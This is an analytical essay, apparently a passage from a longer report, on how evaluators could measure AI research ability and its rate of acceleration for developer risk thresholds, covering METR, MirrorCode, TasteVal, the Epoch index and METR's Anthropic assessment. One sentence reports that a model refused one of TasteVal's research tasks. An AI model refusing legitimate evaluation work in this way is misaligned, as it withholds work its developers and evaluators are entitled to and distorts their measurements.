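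A large AI developer could afford most of this, but money can't shorten the time each person needs to finish a task, even if different people work on different tasks at once. At the 2019–2025 pace, horizons double every 207 days, and a full-time employee works about 1,130 hours in that time. If a task takes longer than that, the best models' horizons would at least double before the first person finished it. Recruitment may become a problem with even shorter tasks. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many of them would have to leave their jobs.

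More money or slower AI progress would ease these practical limits. Human baselines also have a limit in principle, because a task that nobody can do has no human completion time. METR avoided this problem by checking that a person had completed each of its original tasks at least once. If a model did something no person could do, METR would have no t to put into the formula. Setting t to infinity would not help, because the formula would then give every model with a finite horizon no chance of success.

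The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that time horizons will eventually become infinite. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with an infinite horizon need not be arbitrarily capable, so two models could both have infinite horizons even if one were far better. The argument that tests stop separating models above the expert level is therefore right about the 50% time horizon.

METR could postpone the problem by requiring a higher success rate, such as 99%. On the curve described earlier, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of only about 20 seconds, leaving plenty of room to improve on tasks people can do. But METR would need many more tasks, and almost all of them would have to be free of mistakes. If 2% were faulty, a perfect model would score 98% and miss the 99% threshold. A 99% horizon could show that one model makes fewer errors than another, but not that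 it can do harder research.

### Building longer tasks

Lawrence Chan of METR responded to the critique by saying that METR was already working on longer tasks. If METR extended its range from 30 hours to a month, the best models would take about 17 months to progress from 30-hour tasks to month-long ones at the 2019–2025 pace. The longer range would make a threshold of one or two weeks measurable, with some margin on either side, but a two-month threshold would still need tasks longer than two months.

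Whether a longer task is better evidence of danger depends on what makes it long. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. It looks for tasks where each step depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a complicated system in which every repair reveals a new fault. A reader of the critique suspected that a 16-hour task is often just two 8-hour tasks joined together. If so, a model could gain a longer horizon without getting better at running a research project.

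Once METR has a set of tasks, it usually needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, which is quick enough for most release decisions. Building the tasks takes much longer, and models may learn to do them in the meantime. METR is independent and publishes its data and analysis code, which helps meet the requirement that outsiders can check the result. However, it keeps most of the tasks private to prevent developers from training on them, so other outsiders can't repeat the whole test.

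### Timing teams

Some projects are too large for one person but manageable for a group. An evaluator could time a team of ten researchers on a project that takes them six months, then test whether a model can complete it. This would extend the human baseline from what the best individual can do to what the best organisation can do. It would also suit Google's threshold, which concerns the work of whole research teams.

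It is hard to decide how long a team's task is. Ten people working for six months put in about 10,000 hours, but only 1,000 working hours pass. A single expert who did not need meetings might have finished in 4,000. The same success could therefore give a model a horizon of 1,000 hours or 10,000, depending on which number the evaluator chooses. For a threshold, it might be better to leave out the horizon and record whether the model matched the team, at what cost and how quickly.

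Running two baselines on each of 50 such projects would take a million hours of work, or 500 years for one person. An evaluator could realistically time only a few teams, so the upper limit would again depend on one or two results. A developer could save money by using records of its own past projects, but outsiders would have to trust those records, and the model might have seen the results in training. The test would be closely tied to risk, since a model that replaces whole research teams could plainly change how fast AI improves. But a team baseline also can't measure anything beyond the best work a team can do.

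### Estimating times without running them

Evaluators can avoid paying for human baselines by estimating how long people would take. *WeirdML Time Horizons* does this for a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Its author could not afford to pay people, so he asked language models how long a typical AI researcher would need. GPT-5's horizon was 14.5 hours by this method, more than six times METR's figure. The difference could come from the tasks or the estimates, and it is hard to know how much comes from each without timing people.

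METR staff have also suggested using AI to estimate how long tasks would take people, after calibrating it against real times. This could work well for tasks that resemble ones people have done, but nobody would know whether the calibration still held for longer tasks. If a task were beyond any expert, there would be no human time to compare with the estimate.

MirrorCode is a more ambitious attempt to test long tasks without timing people. METR funded it and helped develop it with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new version must match the original's output exactly, including on tests the model never sees. *MirrorCode* (Rein, April 2026) presented preliminary results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

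The full benchmark, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, has 25 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one of them, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Its best version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks (80 to 680 working hours). That range includes the proposed two-month threshold, so even a nearly perfect result would not show whether a model had reached it.

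MirrorCode meets some of the four requirements better than METR's original tasks do. It gives evaluators results within days or weeks, although one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Anyone can repeat most of it, because Epoch AI has released 22 of the 25 programs. But models probably saw the code of many of the original programs during training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they did not seem to have memorised and failed on others they did seem to have memorised. Memory therefore does not explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out some effect.

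MirrorCode may not remain a useful measure for long. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 led by solving 56% of the tasks, and Chan said models seemed to have partly saturated the benchmark during its development. Its connection to AI research is also limited. Rebuilding a program takes sustained engineering, but someone else has already decided what the program should do, and the original's output is the known solution. A program better than the original would fail the tests wherever its output differed.

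## Scoring research when no best answer is known

On many research tasks, unlike in MirrorCode, a model can get credit for improving on existing work. An evaluator needs a way to tell better work from worse, and comparing the work with an existing solution is only one option.

### Four kinds of task

Suppose a developer wants to test a model on a training run that keeps failing.

It could plant the fault itself and ask the model which line is wrong. This task has an **answer key**, or known solution.

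The test could instead ask the model for a repair and accept any that lets the run finish. Nobody has to know a repair in advance, because a **mechanical checker** can determine whether the model's repair works. Programs that verify mathematical proofs do the same job.

Once the run works, the developer could ask the model to reach the same result with as little computing power as possible. A program can measure how much the model used, but nobody knows the smallest amount that would be enough, so the task has an **open-ended score** with no top mark.

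Finally, the developer could ask whether the project was worth pursuing at all. No program can settle that, so the answer needs **expert judgement**.

Premise 3 of the argument against higher thresholds, that tests stop distinguishing between models above the expert level, is true for only some of these tasks.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an internal test called CoBench that uses an answer key. The model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Another model then compares its answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

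This leaves at most 15 points for everything above the level of the staff. Scores near the top may also be misleading. If the engineers were wrong about 5% of the causes, a model that was always right would score 95%, while one that repeated all their mistakes would score 100%.

### Proofs and unsolved problems

In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. In 1966, two mathematicians used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can check this counterexample by hand, although nobody had found one in almost two centuries.

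Long proofs are harder to check by hand, but a program can check them if someone first writes them in a formal language with fixed rules for every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians proved this theorem in the 1990s, but a proof checker can verify a new version without comparing it with theirs. The models also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, for which Anthropic could not have had an answer key.

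A model that solves a problem that experts have failed to solve has outperformed them. Measuring by how much is much harder, because an unsolved problem has no human completion time. The number of years a problem has been open is a poor substitute, since hundreds of people have failed to solve some old problems, while almost nobody has tried others. Evaluators also learn very little when a model fails, because the problem may be impossible.

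Evaluators can partly get around this by giving several models the same unsolved problems. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath includes a set of open problems, and the First Proof project collects others to pose to AI systems. Suppose one model solves 4 problems out of 100, and another solves the same 4 and 8 more. If the two models were equally good, there would be less than a 1% chance that the same model solved all 8 of the problems that only one of them solved. Evaluators can therefore be fairly confident that the second model is stronger, without knowing how long any of the problems would take a person.

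However, each problem works only once. After someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training and answer correctly from memory. Evaluators then need a new batch, which might be easier or harder than the old one. They could compare the two by also giving the new batch to an older model that finished training before either batch was solved. Chess testers use much the same method to compare engines and people who have never played each other. But this requires a steady supply of unsolved problems whose solutions are easy to check and within reach of at least some models.

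When no best answer is known, mathematics research is easier to score than AI research. A proof is right or wrong, whereas most questions about training a model have answers like "this method works somewhat better at this scale". But a model that proves theorems no mathematician can prove might still do little to speed up AI progress, so a threshold based on such proofs would not be closely tied to risk.

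### Racing to train a model

The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to what AI developers do. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Each record builds on earlier ones, and the organisers can check a new record by running the code.

The AI company Prime Intellect gave a version of this contest to 18 models, which had to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. They started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports how much of this gap each model closed. The table shows five of the models, and the share of the gap closed after 24 hours is calculated from Prime Intellect's step counts.

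| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by best result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

No model beat the human record, but the scale extends past it. A model that needed only 2,500 steps would have closed 114% of the gap. There must be a smallest possible number of steps, but nobody knows what it is, so evaluators can't tell how much improvement is still possible.

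A threshold on this scale would have to specify a time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Opus 4.8 after a day, but Opus 4.8 finished with the better result in half the time. The score also depends on the supporting software. Kimi K3 closed 46% of the gap with one set of tools and 52% with another.

The models had no internet access, partly because models in earlier experiments had focused too much on other contestants' work. Even so, Prime Intellect found that none of them produced a fundamentally new method. The best runs used ingredients similar to those already in the research literature, and differed from the other runs in which experiments the models chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results.

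METR uses a constrained version, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to test models before release. When METR (2026) tried it on Mythos 5.1, the model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR thought the result could reflect faster-than-expected progress in some skills that matter for AI research. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the model's training for similar tasks, in which case the score would overstate how well the model does on other research.

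In September, METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks with verifiable results. METR based this mainly on the model's large gain on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which has an open-ended score, and on what Anthropic's staff told it. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, which is the threshold that matters most.

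### TasteVal

A contest like the speedrun tests programming and the choice of experiments together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to separate them, using eight new research tasks such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The first model then decides what to try next. It has five days to finish and can use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours of that time.

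Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding model. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. A model therefore has to beat the best of a small group on each task, which is harder than beating a typical expert.

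The main score is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier on that task is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, versus $9,123 for an expert.

The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers on them often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, in which the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

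Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks so that the best achievable score is far above what experts reach. A direct comparison with the expert would still lose information, because once a model has matched the expert's final result, the multiplier depends only on how quickly it got there, not on what it achieves afterwards. They therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result into human units. In a simplified example, if a new model is four times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.1 times as efficient as the best expert, the new model is 4.4 times as efficient as the expert.

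This is the same method that chess ratings use, and it should keep separating AIs for some time after they surpass people. Training time limits it, however, because the model an AI produces must be trained before it can be scored. If no training run can reach the reference result in less than two hours, even an AI that picks the right experiment first time will need at least two hours. If the reference took 40 hours, the AI's multiplier can't exceed 20.

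A multiplier of 2.3 also does not mean that the model's results are 2.3 times as good. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of final results separately and found that it doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have become much faster at reaching results that an expert could reach, but they have improved more slowly at surpassing those results. A threshold of "10 times the best expert" would have to specify speed or quality, because models would probably reach the two levels years apart.

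### How much of research taste does this cover?

TasteVal gives the model a defined problem and a quick, accurate way to measure progress, but real research often provides neither. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to find their own ways to judge their work. The multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the scoring method and might have done worse without it.

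Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models' submissions contained new ideas. They used an AI model to classify 540 of the submissions by whether each one tuned a known method, combined several, changed part of one, or included something not found in the literature. None of these submissions, and none of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, were in the last group.

Neither the models' nor the experts' submissions contained an invention, so the results don't show that models are unable to invent. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned one and 8% changed part of one. A task that allows 40 hours on a single chip may reward careful adjustment more than invention. If so, evaluators can use TasteVal to show that a model is better than experts at this kind of work, but they can't learn much from it about a model's ability to have ideas that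 nobody else would have had.

TasteVal does fairly well on two of the four requirements for a usable threshold. It can measure models beyond the expert level, and it gives results in days. Outsiders can't repeat it, because its tasks are secret, as most of METR's are.

### Work that only experts can judge

METR also gave Mythos 5.1 two tests that depend more on judgement. In Sunlight, a model conducts open-ended research and writes a report. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, or LMCA, tests reasoning about conceptual arguments that people have rated. Mythos 5.1 did worse than experts on both, despite its strong result on the speedrun. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had a similar impression of the model.

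METR believes that much AI research provides less feedback than tests usually do, and that the feedback is often expensive. Researchers therefore have to predict what will work and find ways to check it. Mythos 5.1 seemed to be below expert level at this, so METR thought it probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR became more confident about this upper bound after using a source it could not disclose.

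Models still did poorly on judgement in November. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included harder and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's own researchers scored them and found none useful.

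Experts can give marks like these with some confidence because they know more about the question than the model does. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes another example from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. Teams used the model in a biology exercise, and experts graded their reports. The graders thought reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders noticed that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

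It is less clear what graders would notice if the model were better than they are. Suppose it rejected a popular research direction for a reason that takes years of work to understand. An expert who did not understand the reason might give that answer a low mark and a weaker model a higher one for recommending the popular direction.

TASTE tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic explains that on the tasks that are hardest to verify, human judgement has to serve as the right answer, and people often disagree. TASTE therefore uses only cases where the experts agree. Even so, individual experts agree with the reference answer about 77% of the time. For each of the 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to pick the one the experts preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. With this many pairs, chance alone could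 move that result by about ten points in either direction.

TASTE can show that today's models have worse judgement than experts, but it could not show that a model had better judgement, because it scores models against answers the experts agreed on. If those answers are right 85% of the time, a model with perfect judgement would score 85%, while a model that perfectly imitated the experts would score 100%. Adding more experts would make the agreed answers more stable but would not correct mistakes that most experts share.

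### Can weaker judges grade stronger models?

AI graders are one possible solution, but general-purpose models are not yet good at this, at least for research ideas. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested eleven leading models on sorting pitches for management research into four levels of quality. On average, they were right 31% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

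Models that Gong and colleagues trained on journals' publication decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts. Years of decisions by many editors apparently contain information that a single expert doesn't have. Such a grader could therefore be useful somewhat above the level of any individual judge. But it learns which work journals accept, and the people who run journals can overlook a good idea.

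Consistency checks can put an upper bound on a model's accuracy without a judge, a human baseline or a known solution. Suppose an evaluator asks a model which of two proposals is better, then asks again with the order reversed. If the model picks a different proposal the second time for 20% of the pairs, one of its two answers must be wrong for each of those pairs. At least 10% of all its answers are therefore wrong, so its accuracy is at most 90%.

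Checking whether a model contradicts itself puts an upper bound on its accuracy, but this bound gets weaker as models improve. A model that never contradicted itself would have no upper bound below 100%, though it might be consistent only because it always preferred the longer proposal. Evaluators can also check whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C, but a model that ranks everything by length would pass that check too.

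### Waiting for the outcome

Many research decisions are better judged by carrying them out and measuring the results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. Guessing that each experiment would score the same as the last one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Because training runs vary randomly, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The models have closed about half of this gap, and would close 90% of it by October 2030 if the trend continued.

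Evaluators can use this scale without knowing how well an expert would predict, so they can compare models above the expert level as easily as below it. The scale includes an estimate of the best possible result, which the speedrun lacks. A model could also predict which research directions will succeed, and evaluators could score those predictions later without understanding the model's reasons.

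Finding out which research ideas work is expensive. TasteVal allows about $100 of computing power per attempt, but testing important ideas in AI research may require large training runs. Suppose 30% of the projects one model recommends succeed, compared with 40% for another model. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need the results of about 350 projects for each model. If each project took three months and $1 million of computing power, the comparison would cost about $700 million.

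A developer would carry out some of those projects anyway, so the extra cost might be much lower. But it would learn the results months after it needed to decide on its precautions, and perhaps after it had replaced both models. It would also usually carry out only the projects it found promising, so it would be least likely to try the ideas that its staff failed to appreciate, which would provide the best evidence of judgement beyond theirs.

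### Scores and danger

Premise 3 is false for tasks with a mechanical checker or an open-ended score. Unsolved problems, the speedrun and TasteVal can all distinguish between models that are better than any expert, until the problems run out or the models approach the best possible result. For questions that only experts can judge, the premise's conclusion is largely right but its reason is wrong. Models better than the experts need not all get top marks, but differences in their marks may reflect the judges' opinions more than the models' ability. Scoring predictions avoids this problem when somebody can afford to test them, so the hardest cases are decisions about what to work on that are slow and expensive to test.

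These are also among the decisions that matter most for a threshold on automated research. A developer could set one today at a TasteVal multiplier of 10, and evaluators would have a reasonable chance of determining when a model had crossed it. As with a chess rating, they would still not know what the score meant for the pace of AI progress. Making experiments ten times as efficient could speed up progress a great deal if experiments are the main constraint, but much less if the main constraint is choosing the right problem or waiting for one very large training run.

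Jaffe and Sherburn made a rough attempt to connect their scores to consequences by putting the recent trend into the AI Futures Project's forecast. The forecast probability that better research taste alone would lead to runaway AI progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe these results as naive extrapolations because the calculation assumes that research taste improves as fast on large projects at leading companies as it does on a single chip. The forecast changed because of how quickly the multiplier has been rising, and the calculation would have needed that trend whether the best model's multiplier was 2.3 or 10.

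## Measuring the rate of AI progress

Jaffe and Sherburn's forecast depended on how fast the TasteVal multiplier was rising. A developer could set a threshold directly on that kind of trend, based on how fast AI is improving instead of how good it is. A rate-of-progress measure compares the current pace with the pace in some earlier period. It doesn't require timing people, because the comparison is with past models. The threshold can be any multiple of the earlier pace, such as the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level.

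To compare two periods, evaluators need a scale that covers both. Few benchmarks do, since almost every model of 2023 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for the models of 2026. A capabilities index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks of differing difficulty into one score for each model.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known index comes from Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks behind it. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the technique comes from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The index treats models as students and benchmarks as exam questions:

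expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one used in chess ratings, with the benchmark in place of the opponent.

Suppose α is 0.1 for two benchmarks, X and Y. Model A takes only X and scores 50%, and model B takes only Y and also scores 50%. Model M takes both, and scores 73% on X and 27% on Y. The formula puts X's difficulty 10 points below M's capability and Y's difficulty 10 points above it. Model B is therefore 20 points more capable than model A, although they never took the same test. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, from every result it has.

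The formula determines only differences, so Epoch AI must choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These choices don't affect a comparison of two rates, because making every point half as large would double both rates.

The index is calculated without any human results. A benchmark's difficulty depends on how models perform on it, so the index can rank models that are all better than any expert. But it needs benchmarks that the best of these models still partly fail.

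Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and combines them with Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the two sets, so AECI scores are not comparable with scores on the public index.

### From a bent line to a ratio

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect a sudden acceleration of the kind that automated AI research might cause. The simplest way is to plot the best models' scores against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a break:

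score before the break = a + s₁t

score after the break = a + s₁T + s₂(t − T)

Here t is time, T is the date of the break, a is the score when t is zero, and s₁ and s₂ are the points gained per year before and after T. The slope ratio is s₂ / s₁. If a developer's models gained 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 points in the year after that, the ratio is 1.9. At the old pace, those 19 points would have taken 1.9 years.

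The ratio is much less certain than the scores. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points, and the developer calculates the later slope from one model at each end of the year. The 19-point gain then has a 95% interval of about 13.5 to 24.5 points, which gives a ratio between about 1.35 and 2.45 even if the earlier slope is known exactly. Waiting a second year would halve the width of this interval, but in that year the developer would make progress that would have taken almost two years at the old pace.

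### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, METR measured Anthropic's rate of progress from inside the company, and it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

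METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

Based on the index and other evidence, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgement to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. Some news coverage left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

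The ratio fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 may be misleading.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

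Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material includes the reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

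A full version might not have settled the matter either. METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The size of the ratio matters because Anthropic's framework sets a threshold at a doubled rate of progress. Cotra reports that in early November the company said it might soon meet this threshold. In August, it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR later calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August report. An index with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.

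### Is every point worth the same?

A slope ratio treats gains from 100 to 110 and from 120 to 130 as equal progress. Doubling the size of every point doesn't change the ratio, but stretching one end of the scale more than the other does.

Suppose a developer's best model scores 100 at the start, 110 after one year and 129 after two. The table shows how reporting the same results on another scale affects the ratio.

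| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the index | 2.000 | 2.041 | 2.111 | 1.7 |
| Index | 100 | 110 | 129 | 1.9 |
| Square of the index | 10,000 | 12,100 | 16,641 | 2.2 |
| A scale that doubles every 10 points | 1 | 2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

All four scales rank the models in the same order, but progress is still short of a doubling on the first scale and has passed OpenAI's fivefold speed-up on the last.

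One reason to prefer the index itself is that, when α is 0.1, each 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by about 2.7, wherever on the scale the gain occurs. But this is a convention about test scores, and it doesn't show that each gain is equally hard to achieve or equally dangerous.

Treating 19 points as "what used to take 1.9 years" avoids the question of how much progress a point represents, but it doesn't reliably measure the speedup, because the developer never covered this part of the scale at its old pace. It took a year to get from 100 to 110, and nobody knows how long the same people with the same tools would have taken to get from 110 to 129. If the next improvements were harder to find, they might have needed three years, and the developer would be moving three times as fast as it otherwise would have. If a new training method had made those points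 easier for everybody to gain, they might have needed only one year, which would mean no speedup.

An earlier acceleration shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October of that year. Epoch's index would therefore have crossed a threshold set at 1.5 times the old pace, but METR's time horizon would not have. The two measures also cover different tasks, so the scale may explain only part of the difference.

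### Where to break the line

The ratio also depends on which years count as "before". Suppose a developer's models gain 10 points in each of 2023 and 2024, 14 in 2025 and 19 in 2026. Progress in 2026 is 1.9 times as fast as in the first two years, 1.7 times as fast as the average of the first three, and 1.4 times as fast as in 2025. An analyst who tries many break dates and keeps the one that shows the largest speed-up will find accelerations even in data that contain only noise.

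In this example, progress speeds up over two years, and no single date marks the change. Epoch AI acknowledges that its paper tests for one break, whereas a real acceleration might be more continuous.

METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so nearly all of it comes after the acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024. A baseline from 2022 and 2023 would probably have given a much larger ratio. If Anthropic's models had followed the same pattern as Epoch AI's index, the two accelerations together would make progress about 3.6 times (1.9 × 1.9) as fast as before 2024. To use such a ratio in a threshold, a developer would have to choose the baseline in advance and keep it. Otherwise, evaluators would measure each acceleration against a pace that already includes the previous ones.

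A single jump can also look like a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on its index when Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line, which put it about five months ahead. If progress had then continued at exactly the old pace, the ratio of total gains to the gains expected from the old trend would have been 1.9 half a year after the jump, 1.4 after one year, and 1.2 after two. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, scored only about a point above the old line, but it was a weaker model, so its score did not show where the frontier was.

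Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks people who saw only the public models could reasonably have believed in a single jump at Mythos. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue along the steeper line. Including the most recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Unreleased models are good evidence because a developer's own researchers use them, but including them makes consistent dating important. Suppose models improve by a steady 10 points a year and each is released four months after the developer finishes it. If an analyst dates the older models by release and the newest by completion, the last year's gain will appear to be 13.3 points instead of 10, a ratio of 1.3, even though progress did not speed up. Outsiders can find the release dates of public models, but only the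 developer knows when it finished the unreleased ones.

### When the component tests saturate

Epoch AI built its index to outlast any single benchmark. When one saturates, the index relies on others, which works only as long as enough hard benchmarks remain.

On a benchmark with an α of 0.1, a 20-point gain in capability raises a model's score from 50% to 88% if the model starts level with the benchmark's difficulty. If the model starts 40 points above the difficulty, the same gain raises its score only from 98.2% to 99.8%. That difference is too small to measure reliably if 2% of the benchmark's answers are wrong. A benchmark so far below a model's capability can still confirm that the model is strong, but it provides almost no information about the slope.

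If most of the benchmarks are like this, a few hard ones determine the newest scores. Those tend to be new, so few models have been tested on them and their difficulty is uncertain. Suppose Anthropic relied on one new benchmark for its latest models and overestimated its difficulty by 5 points. All of those models would score 5 points too high, and a true gain of 19 points in a year would look like 24. If the earlier pace was 10 points a year, progress would appear to be 2.4 times as fast as before instead of 1.9. Underestimating the difficulty by 5 points would make it appear 1.4 times as fast.

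Developers are already running short of hard tests. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had less confidence in its August assessment of its own acceleration because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate.

Faster progress shortens the time a benchmark stays useful. A benchmark with an α of 0.1 is most useful while scores rise from 12% to 88%, which takes a gain of 40 index points. That takes four years at 10 points a year, about two years at 19 points a year, and less than five months at 100 points a year, ten times the old pace. To check whether progress had become ten times as fast, evaluators would have to produce new benchmarks ten times as fast, unless they used tests with open-ended scores. Premise 3 of the argument against higher thresholds therefore holds in a weaker form. The index can measure progress beyond the level of human experts, but only as long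 as evaluators have hard enough tests.

### A different pace for different work

Each index also measures a different mix of skills. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more programming and other agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because he thinks agentic programming matters more for AI that improves AI. A developer could change its measured rate of progress by changing the mix of skills, without changing its models.

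Most tasks in such an index have a clear right answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up since 2024 on three of four measures, but warned that the same may not be true of work whose correctness is harder to verify. TasteVal gives a reason to take this seriously, since the models' efficiency with experiments doubled almost five times as fast as the quality of their final results. If rates of progress can differ that much within one test, the rate on well-specified tasks is weak evidence of the rate on badly specified ones.

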